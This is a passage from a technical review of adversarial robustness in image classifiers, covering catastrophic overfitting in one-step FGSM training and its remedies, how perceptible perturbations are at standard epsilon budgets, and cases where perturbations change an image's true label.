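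Random starts also only postpone the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts, with the step size Wong and colleagues recommended, raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that random starts help a network recover from a collapse as well as avoid one. In its experiments, FGSM training without random starts stayed robust when a few batches of PGD training followed every collapse.

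### GradAlign and N-FGSM

If FGSM training fails because the loss stops being nearly linear, the defender can try to keep it linear. GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, rewards a high value of

the average of cos( gradient at x, gradient at x + η ),

where η is random noise drawn from the whole ball. This average is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the ball and close to 0 if the gradients at different points are unrelated. It dropped sharply at the moment of collapse. The problem doesn't require depth, since even a single filter in a network with one convolutional layer could make the loss highly nonlinear around an image.

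Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that GradAlign prevents the collapse even at large ε, but Zhao and colleagues found that training with GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at ε = 16/255. The best copy of the network saved during training had 17.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the final network had 0%. The two groups may have used different training settings, so GradAlign's success may depend on settings that neither group tested separately.

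N-FGSM needs less computation. It draws the starting noise from a range wider than the epsilon ball and, according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), omits the clipping that would return the perturbation to the ball. The network therefore trains on larger perturbations than the threat model permits. The method's success suggests that random starts do not help only by shortening the perturbation. The noise may also help by changing the point at which the attack computes its gradient.

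### Weight drift or a hidden trigger

Two 2026 studies are about the cause of the collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and most of the fall took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

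Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights do. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed at 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones and measured the training loss and robustness along the way. For pairs of checkpoints from after the collapse, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared along this line, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that training can't correct the drift because the drift barely changes the training loss.

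This differs from Tramèr and colleagues' account, in which training favors masking because it lowers the training loss. Pan's measurement may understate this advantage because the training used softened labels, with a target probability of only about 64% for the correct class. Even a network that matched these labels exactly would have a loss of about 1.4, so a useful reduction could be a small percentage of the total.

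As a remedy, Pan checks PGD accuracy on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best. Combined with a stronger form of one-step training, this averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack across four CIFAR-10 runs, none of which collapsed. Without the reset, two of the four collapsed. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

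The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts there too. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. So the theory better explains why a collapsed network fails to recover than why plain FGSM training collapses in the first place.

Zhao and colleagues propose instead that catastrophic overfitting resembles a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a hidden pattern. On their account, a collapsed network uses the ordinary content of the image but also responds to a faint pattern in the FGSM perturbation that identifies the class. This account extends the idea behind label leaking and would explain how a network can classify FGSM examples well and still fail under any other attack.

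To test for such patterns, they penalised FGSM perturbations that resembled the average perturbation for their class. At ε = 16/255, ordinary random-start training ended with zero accuracy under AutoAttack, while training with the penalty ended at 14.8%. They also noticed that collapsed networks contain weights far from their layer's average, and training with a penalty on these outliers was stable in all three runs.

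Suppressing class patterns prevents the collapse, which is good evidence that they play some part in it. This doesn't establish that they start the collapse, since penalties with very different purposes also prevent it. In the same study, the distributions of perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, although strong class triggers should keep them apart. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation.

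Both accounts could be right, because Pan describes where the weights go and Zhao and colleagues describe what the network responds to once they are there. They disagree more on whether a few weights are responsible. Zhao and colleagues suspect that outlier weights form most of the path from the trigger to the answer. When Pan restored the earlier values of the 20% of weight tensors (blocks of weights) that had changed most, PGD accuracy rose only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. This suggests that the damage is widespread, although each tensor contains many weights and the test did not target individual outliers.

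### What the remedies achieve

Published remedies are hard to compare because researchers tested them with different networks, training schedules and data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained models with more than twenty methods under common conditions, with three runs per method and no extra data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation between runs, and the training time for CIFAR-10 in minutes.

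| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 16.6 ± 0.5% | 33 |
| Random start (Wong and colleagues) | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 21.4 ± 2.2% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 24.9 ± 0.5% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 14.4 ± 3.3% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 26.6 ± 0.1% | 43 |
| PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 21.4 ± 0.2% | 116 |
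| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 26.9 ± 0.2% | 117 |

(CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.)

N-FGSM gets nearly the same robustness as GradAlign in a third of the time. LIET, which removes label information during training, comes within half a percentage point of the best PGD result on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. NuAT does equally well on CIFAR-10 but falls below plain FGSM on CIFAR-100, so a remedy that works on one dataset may not work on another.

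Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This is clearly true of plain PGD, but the one-step methods use weight averaging and plain PGD does not. When PGD also uses averaging, it is slightly ahead on both datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, LIET reaches 19.9% and PGD with averaging reaches 19.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

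The benchmark also makes collapses look milder than they are. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, and the averaged weights often stay robust after the current weights have collapsed. Plain FGSM training therefore scores 37.3%, although Pan saw the same method fall almost to zero partway through training. A large standard deviation can be a sign of such failures. For a method called ELLE, it is 25 percentage points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

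PGD can overstate robustness too. On CIFAR-10, a method called SSAT has 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack. Attacks with very few steps can overstate it even more. After one of the collapses Pan reports, accuracy was still about 86% under a three-step attack with step size 2/255, while ten-step PGD showed that the network had lost its robustness.

### Where one step is still useful

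One-step training remains a sensible choice when ε is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar adversarial examples, as Mądry and colleagues point out. In 12 hours, Wong and colleagues trained an ImageNet network that reached 43% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255. At larger ε, one-step training can save more than half the computing time of PGD training, but the defender should use one of the better remedies, check the network regularly with a many-step attack, and keep a copy from before any collapse.

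FGSM is also a useful first test of a defence, because it takes little compute and a network that fails it is certainly not robust. It can also be a better choice than a many-step attack when the attacker can't see the target's weights. Kurakin and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between undefended ImageNet networks at ε = 16 levels. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one network, 47% to 59% also fooled another, compared with 30% to 46% for BIM and 9% to 15% for many steps towards the least likely class. They suggest that many-step attacks transfer less well because their perturbations fit one network's weights too closely.

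## How visible a perturbation is at each epsilon

The standard budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet are too large to justify by sensor precision, so they depend on the claim that people won't notice the perturbation. But ε limits only how much each pixel value can change. Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on how many values change, in what pattern, and in which part of the image, and on how large the image appears on the screen.

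### Why gradient-sign noise shows

FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, so it changes the image about as much as the epsilon ball allows. Noise drawn uniformly from the ball has an average squared change of ε²/3 per value, about a third of FGSM's.

In a colour image, the red, green and blue values of a pixel each move up or down according to their own gradient sign. Each pixel can therefore change in eight ways. It can become lighter, become darker, or take on one of six tints. Neighbouring pixels often change differently, so the noise looks like fine coloured speckle.

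This speckle is easy to see in smooth areas. Neighbouring pixels in a clear sky may differ by only a level or two, but at ε = 8/255, two neighbours that move in opposite directions can end up about 16 levels apart. In grass or gravel, neighbours often differ by dozens of levels already, so another 16 are hard to pick out. Vision scientists call this effect masking. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) reports something similar in photographs of faces, where attacks seemed easier to spot if the picture showed a lot of skin and was brightly lit.

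The eye is also more sensitive to some patterns than to others. Vision scientists measure this with stripes of different spatial frequencies, given in cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of visual angle. At each frequency, they find the lowest contrast at which an observer can reliably detect the stripes. Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of this threshold. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* explains that a graph of sensitivity against frequency looks roughly like an upside-down U. It usually peaks at a few cycles per degree, so very coarse and very fine patterns need more contrast to be visible.

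*castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies into one model of contrast sensitivity. In this model, sensitivity depends on the pattern's frequency, colour, brightness and area, how quickly it changes, and how far it is from the centre of gaze. The definition of ε includes none of these factors.

Enlarging an image can therefore make the same perturbation easier to see. A typical desktop monitor 60 centimetres away shows roughly 40 pixels per degree. Noise that alternates from one pixel to the next then has 20 cycles per degree, well above the eye's most sensitive range. If someone enlarges a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 256 pixels across, the same noise has 2.5 cycles per degree, close to the eye's peak sensitivity. Real FGSM noise also contains coarser patterns, so some of it is near the peak even without enlargement. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*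 (2026) describes a human study that uses this same enlargement, without smoothing, so that every participant sees the same magnification. People who sit closer to the screen still see coarser noise.

### Peak signal-to-noise ratio

Engineers often summarise distortion with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared change. On the 0-to-1 scale, the largest value is 1. If an attack moves each of the n values by exactly ε, the average squared change is

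(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)/n = nε²/n = ε².

The ratio in decibels is then

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/ε²) = −20 log₁₀ ε.

A higher PSNR means less distortion, and each doubling of ε lowers it by 20 log₁₀ 2, or about 6 decibels.

| ε | Brightness levels | PSNR of full-budget noise | Standard budget for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 48.1 dB | – |
| 2/255 | 2 | 42.1 dB | – |
| 4/255 | 4 | 36.1 dB | ImageNet |
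| 8/255 | 8 | 30.1 dB | CIFAR-10 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 24.0 dB | – |
| 32/255 | 32 | 18.0 dB | – |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 10.5 dB | MNIST |

These PSNRs are the lowest that any perturbation in the ball can have, since no pixel value can change by more than ε. Clipping raises the PSNR a little. If it cancelled half of the changes to an MNIST digit, the PSNR at ε = 0.3 would be 13.5 decibels instead of 10.5.

PSNR depends only on the sizes of the changes, so it ignores their arrangement. Brightening a whole picture by eight levels gives the same 30.1 decibels as raising or lowering each value by eight levels at random. Shifting the black and white columns in the earlier example by one pixel gives 0 decibels, the worst possible score, although the picture looks almost the same. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, note that PSNR does not match human vision on blurring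 and spatial transformations. PSNR also ignores masking, so noise of a given size gets the same score in a photograph of the sky as in one of a lawn.

### SSIM and LPIPS

Researchers have designed other measures to match human judgements more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows, and equals 1 if the images are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal activations:

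d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) is a list of the normalised activations in every layer. The distance is 0 for identical images.

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, calculated both measures for a large collection of adversarial images. They made these images by using a ten-step PGD attack to alter real and AI-generated pictures so that detectors of AI-generated images would misclassify them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all images, next to the PSNR that full-budget noise would have.

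| ε | PSNR at full budget | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 0.24 ± 0.13 |
| 32/255 | 18.0 dB | 0.47 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.16 |

The scores get steadily worse as ε grows, but they also vary a lot at each ε. At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is almost as large as its mean, so the same ε distorts some images several times as much as others by this measure. Eddoubi and colleagues point out that a small distance does not mean a change is invisible, and they decline to call their perturbations imperceptible.

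There is some evidence that LPIPS follows human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with how often people noticed perturbations from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The correlation was 0.94 when they calculated LPIPS with AlexNet, an early image classifier. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS did better than the L2 norm.

This correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about individual pictures. Attacks with the same LPIPS limit also differed in visibility. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the perturbations from one attack and 27% of those from another.

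### Different attacks at the same epsilon

The earliest comparison of this kind is informal. In *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) looked at a few hundred adversarial examples made from ImageNet photographs and estimated when the changes became visible. They put the threshold at an L∞ norm of about 15 brightness levels for gradient-sign noise and about 100 for L-BFGS.

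The two attacks had much closer thresholds when measured by the average change per value instead of the largest, with both at about 15 levels. An L-BFGS perturbation can have a much larger maximum for the same average because L-BFGS concentrates its changes on the object, while FGSM spreads them evenly over the picture. Luo and colleagues call these figures rough and say they depend heavily on the image and the network. Their criterion was also lenient. At the L-BFGS threshold, for example, the perturbation had become slightly visible in almost all cases, so people could presumably have noticed it in some pictures at much lower levels.

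Their results also suggest that these attacks cannot find a hidden adversarial example for some images. When the perturbations were at most slightly visible, the networks still had the correct label among their top five guesses for 10% to 20% of the images.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, made the same point with MNIST. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which penalises the L1 and L2 norms but does not limit L∞, to make adversarial examples for three undefended networks. They then tested whether these transferred to the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.3. The attack's confidence setting determines how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others. The PSNR values below are estimated from the mean L2 norms.

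| Attack | Success rate | Mean L1 norm | Mean L2 norm | Mean L∞ norm | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.8 | 6.5 dB |
| EAD, low confidence | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 20.5 dB |
| EAD, higher confidence | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 13.6 dB |

In the first two rows the L∞ norm is the same, but PGD changes the digit 14 times as much in total. Sharma and Chen printed examples from these two settings side by side. They judged that EAD distorted the digits far less, and that PGD's noise was obvious at ε = 0.3. The comparison somewhat favors EAD, because its low-confidence examples fooled the defended network much less often than PGD's did. But even when EAD's success rate was close to PGD's, its total change was only about a fifth as large.

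Concentrating a change does not always make it harder to notice. In a study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed 39% of L∞ perturbations at ε = 8/255 and 51% of L2 perturbations with a norm of about 9.4. In a 224 × 224 colour image, that L2 norm gives a PSNR of 32 decibels, slightly better than the 30 decibels of noise that uses the full 8/255 budget. The L2 attack may therefore have been more noticeable despite its better PSNR. The comparison is rough because the two attacks targeted different networks and the L∞ attack may not have used its whole budget.

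An attack can be much easier to see when it uses more of its budget. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues tested four black-box attacks on a face-recognition system. For each attack, 110 online workers each looked at ten faces, some altered and some not, and judged which were altered. Eleven workers judged each face. At a nominal budget of 16, the majority judged 95% of faces correctly for Square, 64% for NES, 60% for Bandits and 55% for SimBA. Square uses its full budget on every image, while the others stop as soon as they succeed. Square's average L2 change was 11.6, compared with 4.4 to 5.8 for the others.

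A perturbation's size doesn't fully explain how visible it is, as a study of attacks on vision-language models (which answer questions about pictures) shows. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten participants 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with ε = 16 levels. The average changes and PSNR values are their measurements for each attack.

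| Attack | Average change per value | PSNR | Share that participants picked as altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 13.8 levels | 24.9 dB | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 levels | 24.3 dB | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.9 levels | 27.1 dB | 32% |
| M-Attack | 7.9 levels | 28.6 dB | 30% |

The two attacks with larger changes were easier to see. But participants picked AnyAttack much more often than SSA-CWA, and AnyAttack's changes were slightly smaller, so the pattern of the noise must have mattered too. The percentages rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates, because participants believed that exactly half of the images were altered and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The four percentages therefore had to average 50%.

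### What people notice

Papers often call adversarial perturbations imperceptible without testing whether people can see them. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) argues that attacks leave visible artefacts when they have to work reliably against robust networks. Several groups have measured how often people notice perturbations at a known ε, and their results differ widely.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025) report the highest detection rates, in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They asked 330 people recruited online to judge whether each of 50 bird photographs had been altered. The photographs showed ten birds in five versions each, one unaltered and the others perturbed at ε = 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw an unaltered image beside one at 8/255, then another unaltered image beside one at 1/255. They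 missed almost all of the perturbations at 1/255 but detected more than half at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

Parts of this design probably helped the participants. They saw each bird five times, so they could compare versions from memory. Four-fifths of the images were altered, so a participant who leaned towards answering "altered" would have had a high detection rate regardless of eyesight.

Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers a photograph from a 100-class subset of ImageNet for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then a second photograph for one second, and asked whether the two photographs were the same. For L∞ attacks, the workers answered "different" for 7% of pairs at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, so the perturbation at 4/255 raised the rate by only about seven percentage points.

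Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, showed 36 people 31 pairs of pictures, with the original always on the left and its altered copy on the right. Participants rated a pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that didn't annoy them, and 3 if they saw one that did. The average rating rose from 1.14 at an ε of 1 level to 1.44 at 4 levels, 1.96 at 8, 2.54 at 16 and 2.86 at 32.

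Shah and colleagues converted these ratings into probabilities by assuming a normal distribution. They report that the chance of a random person seeing a difference in a random picture is 17% at 4 levels, 48% at 8 and 78% at 16. These figures are probably too low, because they match the part of the normal curve above 2, but someone who gives a rating of exactly 2 has already seen a difference.

The average ratings put firmer limits on how often people saw a difference. A rating of 2 is one point above the minimum of 1, and a rating of 3 is two points above it, so an average of 1.96 means people saw a difference in 48% to 96% of cases. The same calculation gives 22% to 44% at 4 levels and at least 77% at 16. The study has no comparable figure for identical pairs, and participants knew which picture was altered.

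Zhao, Li and colleagues obtained lower rates in a separate test of M-Attack-V2. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". At ε = 8 levels, they identified 27.4% of the altered images and correctly labelled 93.1% of the clean ones. At ε = 16 levels, those rates were 42% and 98%.

The next table compares the four studies, with ε in brightness levels. The figures for Shah and colleagues are the limits calculated from the average ratings.

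| Study | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | very few | under half | over half | over 80% | – |
| Shah and colleagues | 7–14% | 8–15% | 22–44% | 48–96% | at least 77% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | – | 7% | 11% | 39% | – |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | – | – | – | 27% | 42% |

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) also reports that volunteers performed at chance level when trying to identify images perturbed at 4/255.

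### Why the studies disagree

At 8/255, the detection rates range from 27% to over 80%, partly because the attacks differ. With a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 changes each value by an average of only 5.9 levels, which gives a PSNR of 32 decibels instead of 30. Laidlaw and colleagues made their perturbations against networks already trained to resist the same attack, and such perturbations may follow the content of a picture more closely than those made against ordinary networks.

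Visibility probably also depends on the picture. Bird photographs often have a plain sky or a blurred background, where fine noise would be easier to see. A street scene or a forest would hide more of it. No study compared the same perturbations on smooth and textured pictures under otherwise equal conditions, so the size of this effect is hard to estimate.

The instructions differed even more. A person who has just seen an example of the noise and can study each picture has a much easier task than one who sees two pictures for a second each with a gap between them. The answer options can also affect the result, because someone who is unsure must still choose one when the only options are "altered" and "unaltered". *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human tests of adversarial examples, therefore uses a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real".

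False alarms explain more of the gap than the table suggests. The participants in the M-Attack-V2 study were cautious at ε = 16 and flagged only 2% of the clean images. Signal detection theory, the standard method for separating an observer's sensitivity from their caution, makes it possible to estimate how they would have done with a different attitude. It treats each picture as giving the observer a certain strength of evidence, which follows a normal distribution with a higher average for altered pictures. The observer answers "altered" if the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

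d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a normal curve. For 42% and 2%, this gives −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85. An observer with the same d′ who was equally willing to make either kind of mistake would detect about 82% of the altered images and wrongly flag 18% of the clean ones. At ε = 8, d′ is 0.88, and the same observer would detect about 67% and wrongly flag 33%.

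These conversions are approximate because they treat many people and pictures as one observer looking at one kind of picture. But they show why a detection rate of 42% doesn't mean the other 58% of the images were indistinguishable from clean ones. The same people might have detected most of those if they had been more willing to call an image perturbed.

For ImageNet-sized photographs, the results suggest that most people miss a perturbation of one or two levels. At four levels, detection depends heavily on how closely people look, and at eight, people who know what to look for can often find it. Plain FGSM should be among the easier attacks to notice at any ε, because it changes almost every pixel value by the full ε. A visible perturbation may still leave the content of the picture unchanged.

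None of the four studies used images as small as CIFAR-10's, although 8/255 is the standard budget for that dataset. At its original size on a typical monitor, a 32-pixel image covers less than one degree of the visual field, so both the noise and the object are hard to see. People usually enlarge such an image to see what it shows, which also brings the noise closer to the spatial frequencies that the eye detects best.

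## When a perturbation changes the right answer

A large enough perturbation can make an image unrecognizable or turn it into an image of something else. The epsilon-ball threat model allows visible changes but assumes that neither happens inside the ball. A classifier therefore counts as correct only if it keeps giving the original label, even for images where people would no longer agree with that label.

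Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, express the assumption with a labelling function O, which returns the class that people see in an image, or a special "garbage" value if they see none. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but not the value of O. In an invariance adversarial example, the value of O changes to another class and the classifier's answer stays the same, so the classifier is wrong about the altered image. The usual scoring still counts it as robust.

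### A grey image at ε = 0.5

If ε is large enough, the assumption has to fail. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, set ε = 0.5, and let g be the uniformly grey image whose values are all 0.5. For any image x and any pixel value i,

0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, so |0.5 − xᵢ| ≤ 0.5, and therefore ‖g − x‖∞ ≤ 0.5.

The grey image g is therefore inside the ball around every image. A classifier that is robust at a picture of a cat must label g "cat", so it can't also be robust at a picture of a dog, which would require it to label g "dog". The most common digit in the MNIST test set is 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 11.35% at this ε. A classifier that labels every image "1" reaches that limit.

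Mądry and colleagues used the grey image to reject an earlier paper's report, based on FGSM alone, of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. FGSM never produces the grey image from black and white digits, because it either moves each pixel by the full 0.7 or leaves it unchanged.

The same argument applies to any two images with different labels whose pixel values differ by at most 2ε, because the image halfway between them lies in both balls. At ε = 0.3, the balls around two MNIST digits overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 0.6. This almost never happens, because some pixel is usually ink in one digit and blank in the other. So the digits in the dataset don't rule out robustness at 0.3, but people might still see a different digit in some altered image that resembles nothing in the dataset.

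### Why MNIST tolerates 0.3

At ε = 0.3, an attacker can brighten a black pixel to at most 0.3 and darken a white one to no lower than 0.7. Ink and background still differ by at least 0.4, which usually leaves the digit readable. The smallest difference is 0.5 at ε = 0.25 and 0.2 at ε = 0.4.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes this noise, except in the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested how well rounding works without adversarial training in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. The table gives the accuracy that remained after many different attacks.

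| Network | Clean | L∞ up to 0.3 | L2 up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| With rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |

Rounding alone gives nearly three-quarters of the L∞ robustness that adversarial training does. The median size of the smallest successful L∞ perturbation was 0.34 for both networks, so the advantage of adversarial training depends partly on testing at 0.3. This robustness carries over poorly to other threat models. In the last column, completely changing a few pixels defeats the adversarially trained network more often than the ordinary one.

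Adversarial training leads networks to a similar trick. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST networks, they found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

ReLU(αx − β),

where x is one pixel value and α and β are constants. If α is 1, the output is zero for every pixel below β, so no permitted noise can affect a pixel that starts below β − ε. Mądry and colleagues also built these filters into a network by hand and trained it normally, but PGD fooled it on every test image. One possible reason is that a ReLU filter flattens changes only to dark pixels, while rounding flattens changes to both dark and bright ones.

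*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that networks with an explicit thresholding layer need significantly fewer MNIST images to become robust. Thresholding does not offer a similar shortcut for photographs.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance adversarial examples on MNIST. For each original image, their program slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, picked the closest match, and used it to construct a perturbation within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

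The last column follows from these success rates. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer whenever they did, and the usual scoring would count each change as an error.

| ε and method | New digit | Highest robust accuracy for a classifier that agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, program | 21% | 79% |
| 0.3, by hand | 26% | 74% |
| 0.4, program | 37% | 63% |
| 0.4, by hand | 88% | 12% |

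Mądry and colleagues' network has 88% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, which is above both limits for that budget. The limits are uncertain by roughly ten percentage points because they are based on so few digits, but a more skilful editor could also lower them. When people gave an altered digit a new label at ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network never agreed with them, while an undefended network agreed 33% of the time.

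Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 examples, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the examples made by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it applies to the original labels, which no longer fitted many of the images.

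A smaller training budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even networks trained at ε = 0.2 were more vulnerable to these examples than undefended networks. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, a network can ignore such meaningful changes and still do well on the test set because it relies on features that are too robust. These are the opposite of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. In MNIST, for instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and noise of size 0.4 barely affects that count. Outside this tidy dataset, the count is a poor predictor of which digit someone wrote.

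Replacing L∞ with a better distance can't fully solve the problem. Suppose some distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. A program could then classify every image correctly by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

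For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues rely on earlier work. In one example, a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Other researchers reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images at 25/255 and blended one class into another at 32/255. All of these perturbations are at least twice the standard budget of 8/255.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

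Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that perturbations within the standard budget can also change an image's correct label. Their best CIFAR-10 network had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, misclassifying 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three people labelled those 2,629 images and then the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

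The judges therefore labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on these images than on the originals. If they mean percentage points, the judges scored about 89% on the originals. The attack would then account for about 6.6 of the 9.5 points missing from overall accuracy, and the rest would come from images that were already hard to label.

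Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image altered by AutoAttack as valid if two of four judges (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, about 2.8% of the test set, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the perturbation had in effect changed the correct label. The others, about 4.4% of the test set, showed no clear object. Leaving out all the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

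All three judges were members of the research team, and they may have expected some images to be invalid. The rule for invalid images also doesn't account for whether people could label the original. But the attack targeted the network, so the study doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed against them. The assumption that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images is also generous. The study is good evidence that some labels become wrong at 8/255, but the 90% figure is a rough estimate.

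### A plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to their loss under attack. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, the formula would be

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the loss never falls below 0.48. To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

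accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of 89.8%, close to the estimate for people. They suggest that invalid images explain both figures.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The plateau is about 16 percentage points above the best accuracy any of their networks reached, so it depends on the formula holding far beyond the data. A second formula gave a minimum loss of 0.52, which the same line converts to about 87% accuracy. All the networks were also WideResNets trained by one method. Even the best of them misclassified 6.3% of the unaltered images, and those errors count against robust accuracy at any ε.

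Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10^21. The estimate is very sensitive to the target accuracy because, at that scale, accuracy barely rises with more computation. Their fitted curve gives about 86% accuracy at 10^25 operations and about 89% at 10^30. An error of one percentage point in the figure for human accuracy could therefore change the estimate by several orders of magnitude, or put the target above the highest accuracy the curve can reach. They also conclude that larger training runs alone are not a practical solution, which doesn't depend on the exact number.

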